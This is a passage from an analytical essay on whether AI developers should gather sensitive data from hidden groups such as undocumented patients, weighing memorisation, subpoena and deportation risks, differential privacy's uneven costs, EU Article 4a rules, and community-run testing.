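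Adding more text can also worsen how a model represents a group. Deas and colleagues found that some of the supposed African American Language in web corpora was rap lyrics or posts from corporate social media accounts. They estimated that more than a quarter of such texts in C4 might be unsuitable for a model to imitate and might reinforce stereotypes. This estimate is uncertain because their three annotators agreed on suitability little more than chance would predict. The risk also applies mainly to scraped text, since what members of a group write for a stated purpose is less likely to be caricature.

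However, developers may be able to fix a chatbot's worst mistakes without members' data. A lawyer can write the answer to whether an emergency department may turn away an undocumented patient. Members know other things, such as which receptionists ask for papers when the law doesn't require them to. Developers should learn all they can from experts such as lawyers before asking frightened people for information.

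### What could happen to the people in the data

The details in an account can identify its author even if an editor has disguised the style. Suppose a county has 2,000 undocumented adults, of whom half are women, a tenth come from Honduras, a fifth are in their forties and a twentieth clean offices at night. If these traits are unrelated, an account that reveals all four would fit only about one person.

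Her account may also reappear in a chatbot's answers. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that models memorise data points that are poorly represented in a dataset, and that the right prompt can expose these more easily than other data points. It also cites research in which training a model to treat groups equally made minority members' data more likely to leak. Giving ten documents a weight of 50 could therefore make the model fairer to the group and more dangerous to the ten people who wrote them. Someone who already knows part of a story, such as a former husband, could type its opening and see how the model continues.

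Consent from the people who give accounts does not protect the other people those accounts expose. If a group of day labourers describe the car park where they wait for work, they expose everyone else who waits there, even if their own names are removed. The US Army did not need names to plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942. The Census Bureau helped by giving it counts of how many lived in small areas.

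A developer who means to protect the data may also lose control of it. After improperly giving ICE data on millions of people, Medicaid officials sent the same dataset again by mistake, according to Joffe-Block. ICE deleted the second copy, then found a day later that half a dozen users still had the first. An ICE official told the court that the agency could not be certain it had found every version. In November 2026, a judge ordered New York City to comply with a federal subpoena for information about residents of a homeless shelter (Scripps News, *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC*, 2026). A university or an AI company could receive a subpoena too.

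Courts have not always treated such sharing as an emergency. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a federal judge let the US health department go ahead with a plan to share aid recipients' details with Homeland Security and other agencies. The nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm.

To test the fourth premise, suppose that 300 contributors improve a chatbot enough to spare 20 patients serious harm. If immigration officers have a 5 percent chance of obtaining the data file, and would then deport 60 contributors, the expected number of deportations is three. If a deportation is as bad as one of the prevented harms, collecting the data looks worthwhile until the chance of exposure reaches one in three.

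A favourable total in this calculation doesn't show that the contributors got a fair deal, because the people who benefit may not be the people who bear the risk. Also, nobody knows whether the risk is really 5 percent. Immigrants who enrolled in Medicaid while the agency was promising not to use their information for enforcement could reasonably have put it near zero. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by keeping less data for less time, but cannot predict what a future government will demand.

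### A health chatbot and a classifier

The premises give opposite results for two models that might learn from the same accounts.

| Premise | Chatbot that advises undocumented patients | Classifier that detects undocumented people |
|---|---|---|
| Models affect the group | Yes, if patients or their relatives consult it | Yes, including people who never use it |
| Missing data makes the model worse | Probably, on questions about fear and everyday practice | Yes, it misses more people |
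| More data would make it better | To some extent, after the developer has corrected its legal information | Yes, it finds more people |
| The benefit exceeds the risk | Possibly, if the data are few and short-lived | Not for the people it finds |

Suppose an agency runs the classifier on one million people, of whom 40,000 are undocumented. At first it detects 24,000 of them and wrongly flags 28,800 others. After training on more data, it detects 32,000 and wrongly flags 9,600. The second version would score higher on any standard test, and 19,200 documented people would be better off with it. But it also exposes another 8,000 undocumented people whom the gap in the training data had protected.

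ICE already uses a related tool, ELITE. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* describes it as an app built by Palantir that maps potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each and a score for how likely the person's address is to be current. Fortune (2026) reported that it draws on Medicaid and other government databases. According to the ACLU, officers can also see a target's name, photograph, date of birth and immigration file number. These descriptions don't suggest that ELITE infers legal status from someone's writing, so it resembles the classifier more in purpose than in method. Its address score shows why fuller records are dangerous, since each new clinic visit could confirm where a patient lives.

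The chatbot and the classifier are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. Accounts by people known to be undocumented are the examples someone would need to train a classifier. A chatbot that adapts its advice to undocumented users first has to infer which users are undocumented, and that inference may remain in a stored conversation. The developer could avoid this inference by giving the same information to everyone who asks about going to hospital, including what staff may ask and who can see the answers, though citizens would spend a few extra seconds reading it.

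Under these conditions, the case for the chatbot is reasonable but narrow. It supports collecting test questions and legal corrections, which reveal little about anyone, but it is much weaker for collecting life stories for training.

### Refusal, collective control and the harm of absence

Defenders of refusal argue that not every gap is a defect. They say that people who keep out of a dataset have made a decision, and that a developer who works around that decision overrides them, however good the resulting model is. The anthropologist Audra Simpson, who studied her own Mohawk community, argued that a researcher may decline to publish what the community does not want outsiders to know. Even people with no special reason to hide are often reluctant to have their data shared. Datta and colleagues cite a Pew poll in which 64 percent of US adults were uncomfortable with companies or other bodies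 sharing their data with outside researchers to improve society.

Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty want Indigenous peoples to control the data about them rather than be left out of it. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published its CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under these principles, an Indigenous people should share in the benefits of data about it and help decide who uses the data, even when each individual has consented. That addresses the car park problem directly, because the labourers who did not contribute would have a say through the group.

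Applying the principles to a hidden population is difficult. Many Indigenous peoples have governments or councils with recognised authority, and many want outsiders to count them accurately. Undocumented migrants have no council, and electing one would require a list of voters. Unions of sex workers or people who use drugs can speak from experience, but they cannot show that they represent people who have told nobody about their work or drug use. A group's leaders could also silence someone who wants to be heard. The most workable version may be a veto, in which the developer stops a project if an organisation that the group's members trust objects to it. The organisation's approval would not replace each contributor's consent.

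Other writers regard absence from the data as a harm in itself. The lawyer Jonas Lerman argued in 2013 that people left out of big data could lose public services and political influence, because governments and companies would plan around the people they could see. In a related example from US lending, Datta and colleagues argue that a rule meant to protect people helps to sustain discrimination in mortgages. The rule generally bars creditors from collecting demographic information about applicants, and without that information nobody can show that lenders reject members of a particular group more often.

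This is a good argument for counting people but a weaker one for training on what they write. A city deciding whether to fund a needle exchange needs an estimate of how many residents inject drugs, which a short anonymous survey can supply, but it doesn't need a language model trained on their stories. Refusal also has a drawback that its defenders sometimes understate. Outsiders keep writing about people who refuse, and a model will still answer questions about heroin users even if none of them contributes any writing.

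### Differential privacy

Developers who do collect sensitive data can limit what a model reveals about any one person. The standard technique is differential privacy, which adds randomness to a calculation so that its result would be almost as likely if one person's data were absent. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the training procedure. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

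Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including the person can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. If ε is 1, the limit is 2.7 times, and if ε is 5, it is 148 times. Developers often use a looser version that adds a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side.

The randomness causes larger relative errors for small groups. Suppose a clinic publishes how many patients it has from two groups, one of 20,000 and one of 20, and adds noise that typically changes each count by 10, which corresponds to an ε of 0.1. The typical error is 0.05 percent of the larger count and 50 percent of the smaller one.

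Datta and colleagues cite a finding that the method the US Census Bureau adopted for 2020 lowered the population counts of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by 34 percent on average. They point out that such errors can affect federal funding for roads and schools. Reservation residents are a small population, though not a hidden one. The 34 percent figure appears to come from a trial on 2010 data, and the bureau revised its method before publishing the 2020 counts, so the figure is better evidence of the risk than of errors in the published counts.

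The usual method for training a neural network privately is DP-SGD. For each training example, the program calculates a gradient, the change to the model's internal numbers that would most quickly reduce its error on that example. It shortens ("clips") any gradient longer than a fixed limit, adds the gradients together with random noise, and uses the result to update the model.

Clipping gradients and adding noise can both hurt a group with few examples. A model makes larger errors on unfamiliar text, which tend to produce longer gradients. If the limit is 1, clipping removes nine-tenths of a gradient of length 10 but leaves one of length 0.8 unchanged. The gradients from thousands of ordinary documents can outweigh the noise when they point in the same direction, but those from ten documents may not.

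*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found this pattern in several tasks. DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and more for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. In one test in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and by 68 points for the underrepresented one. But on two datasets about people, the same paper found that the minority group did not always lose the most accuracy. In one comparison, the model lost more accuracy for men than for women, although it had been less accurate for women to begin with. A group's loss depends on both its size and the complexity of its data, though none of the groups in these tests was a hidden population.

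More recent work has explained this uneven loss of accuracy and partly reduced it. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives the loss mathematically for a simple network and traces it to clipping, unequal amounts of data, and differences between the groups' features. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) raised accuracy for the worst-off classes by using a clipping limit that adjusts during training but cannot fall below a set minimum. A review, *SoK* (2023), reports that PATE produced smaller disparities than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy. PATE trains many models on separate parts of the data, then trains a final model only on their noisy votes. It seems a poor fit for a very small group, because ten people's records would be scattered over many models.

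The gains have not reached everyone. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) combined differential privacy with methods for making predictions fairer. Most subgroups kept acceptable accuracy, but the models learned almost nothing about some. In data on reoffending, one underrepresented racial subgroup had accuracy losses of up to 49 percent. That subgroup also kept strong privacy under only one of five fairness methods when ε was 3, and under none when ε was 5, while other subgroups stayed protected.

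*On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that, in two basic language-learning tasks, the looser version of differential privacy need not slow the rate at which error falls as data accumulate. This result is of little use to a hidden group, whose text is not accumulating. The paper also warns that differential privacy does not make a dataset representative. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that private training made language models less likely to prefer stereotyped sentences when scoring them, but did not consistently reduce bias when the models wrote text or answered questions.

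Differential privacy also leaves the group itself exposed. For k people together, the limit grows from e^ε to e^(kε). With an ε of 1, it is 2.7 for one person and about 22,000 for ten, which offers no practical protection. If ten labourers mention the car park, the model may learn where it is. Many versions protect each document separately, so a contributor who writes 20 documents gets the same weak guarantee as a group of 20 people with one each. Datta and colleagues add that privacy in language depends on who is telling what to whom. A fact that a patient can safely tell a nurse may be dangerous if an employer learns it, and ε does not reflect that difference.

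### Sensitive data under European law

European law explicitly allows some uses of sensitive data to correct bias. Until July 2026, the relevant rule was Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, which covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding on public benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader rule, Article 4a. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

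Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and anyone who provides or uses other AI systems and models. The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and it must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms.
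- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

These are the same safeguards that Article 10(5) imposed. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for the extended rule to stay strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope. For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits tests for bias but does not require them. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but the amendment postponed this duty to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 4a is in a part of the Act that already applies, so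 these providers can use sensitive data to prepare.

The first condition is harder to judge than it looks. Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that generating each group's records separately usually reduced disparities. Under strong differential privacy, however, the records became less useful and served the minority worse when the groups differed in size. A developer could cite such results to argue that it needs the real data. Also, if people have no records, a program has nothing of theirs to imitate.

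Article 4a applies only to EU law's special categories of personal data. The annotations in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* list health, sex life, sexual orientation, and racial or ethnic origin among them. The article therefore covers data that identify people as gay or as injecting drugs. It does not cover immigration status, even though that information could get undocumented patients deported. A developer may hold a field marking patients as undocumented without meeting the six conditions for that field, although ordinary data protection law still applies and the patients' health records remain special category data.

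A separate proposal would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their text would let companies process personal data without consent to develop and run AI, on the basis of a "legitimate interest" (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many companies already rely on that basis, but its legality has been disputed. The member states also want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymised data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position only in February 2027.

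If that rule passes, a company could train on a sex worker's public forum posts without asking her. The GDPR already lets people object to such processing, but to do so she might have to tell the company which pseudonym is hers.

In the United States, Certificates of Confidentiality offer some protection by barring researchers from disclosing identifiable, sensitive data in legal proceedings without the participant's consent. Federally funded health research that collects such data receives a certificate automatically, but a company collecting accounts to improve a product would not. Medicaid data have no comparable safeguard, and their protection has depended on litigation. Law360 reports that the judge in the Medicaid case told the 22 states and the administration to agree on the proper scope of his order.

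### Leaving the gap open

A developer who decides against collecting data can still reduce the harm. The easiest step is to document the gap in a notice that names the group, explains why its members are missing, and lists the uses that the gap makes unsafe. A nurse might act differently after reading "This model was trained on data from people who attended clinics, so a low score for someone with no recent visits does not mean low risk," whereas "Data may not be representative" is too vague to help a hospital. The notice will only work if the nurse sees it, and a company may treat it as permission to sell the model anyway.

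Software can enforce the same warning by withholding a prediction. Usually it does this when the model's confidence is low, but that would not have helped Rosa, whose nearly empty file produced a confident risk estimate of 2 percent. Her health plan would do better to give no score to anyone with fewer than two visits in the past year, and to offer all of them a blood test. In the earlier example of 1,000 members who avoid clinics, 200 had undiagnosed diabetes, so the plan would find one case for every five tests if everyone accepted. It would not need to know who was undocumented. Many would refuse a test at a clinic, so the plan might have to post kits or work through pharmacies. If the plan only withheld the score, Rosa would still not be offered a test.

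Human review helps only when the reviewer has information the model lacks. A clerk reading Rosa's file sees the same few lines the model was given. An outreach nurse in her neighbourhood may know why the file is so short, but writing the reason down would create the record that Rosa avoided. Review is also too slow for a chatbot that answers at once. It suits decisions that are few and serious, such as ending someone's benefits. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the model without recording the person's status.

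Community organisations can test models while keeping the data themselves. A migrants' health charity might write 200 questions based on what its clients ask, put them to a chatbot, and have its own staff judge the answers. It would send the developer the failure rate and a description of each type of error. Thirty unsafe answers would mean a failure rate of 15 percent, give or take 5 points if the questions were a random sample of what clients ask. The charity would keep the questions private, partly so that the developer could not train the chatbot to pass that test.

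This arrangement gives the developer less information than a dataset would, and the developer has to trust judgements it cannot check. The developer also has to pay for them, which could make the charity reluctant to publish bad results. If the chatbot runs on the company's servers, the company will see the questions, so the charity should either remove anything that could identify a client or test a downloadable model on its own computer. The charity could be subpoenaed as easily as New York City was, and a small charity may have worse security than a large company. The charity can best protect its clients by writing the questions from memory and keeping no record of who asked them.
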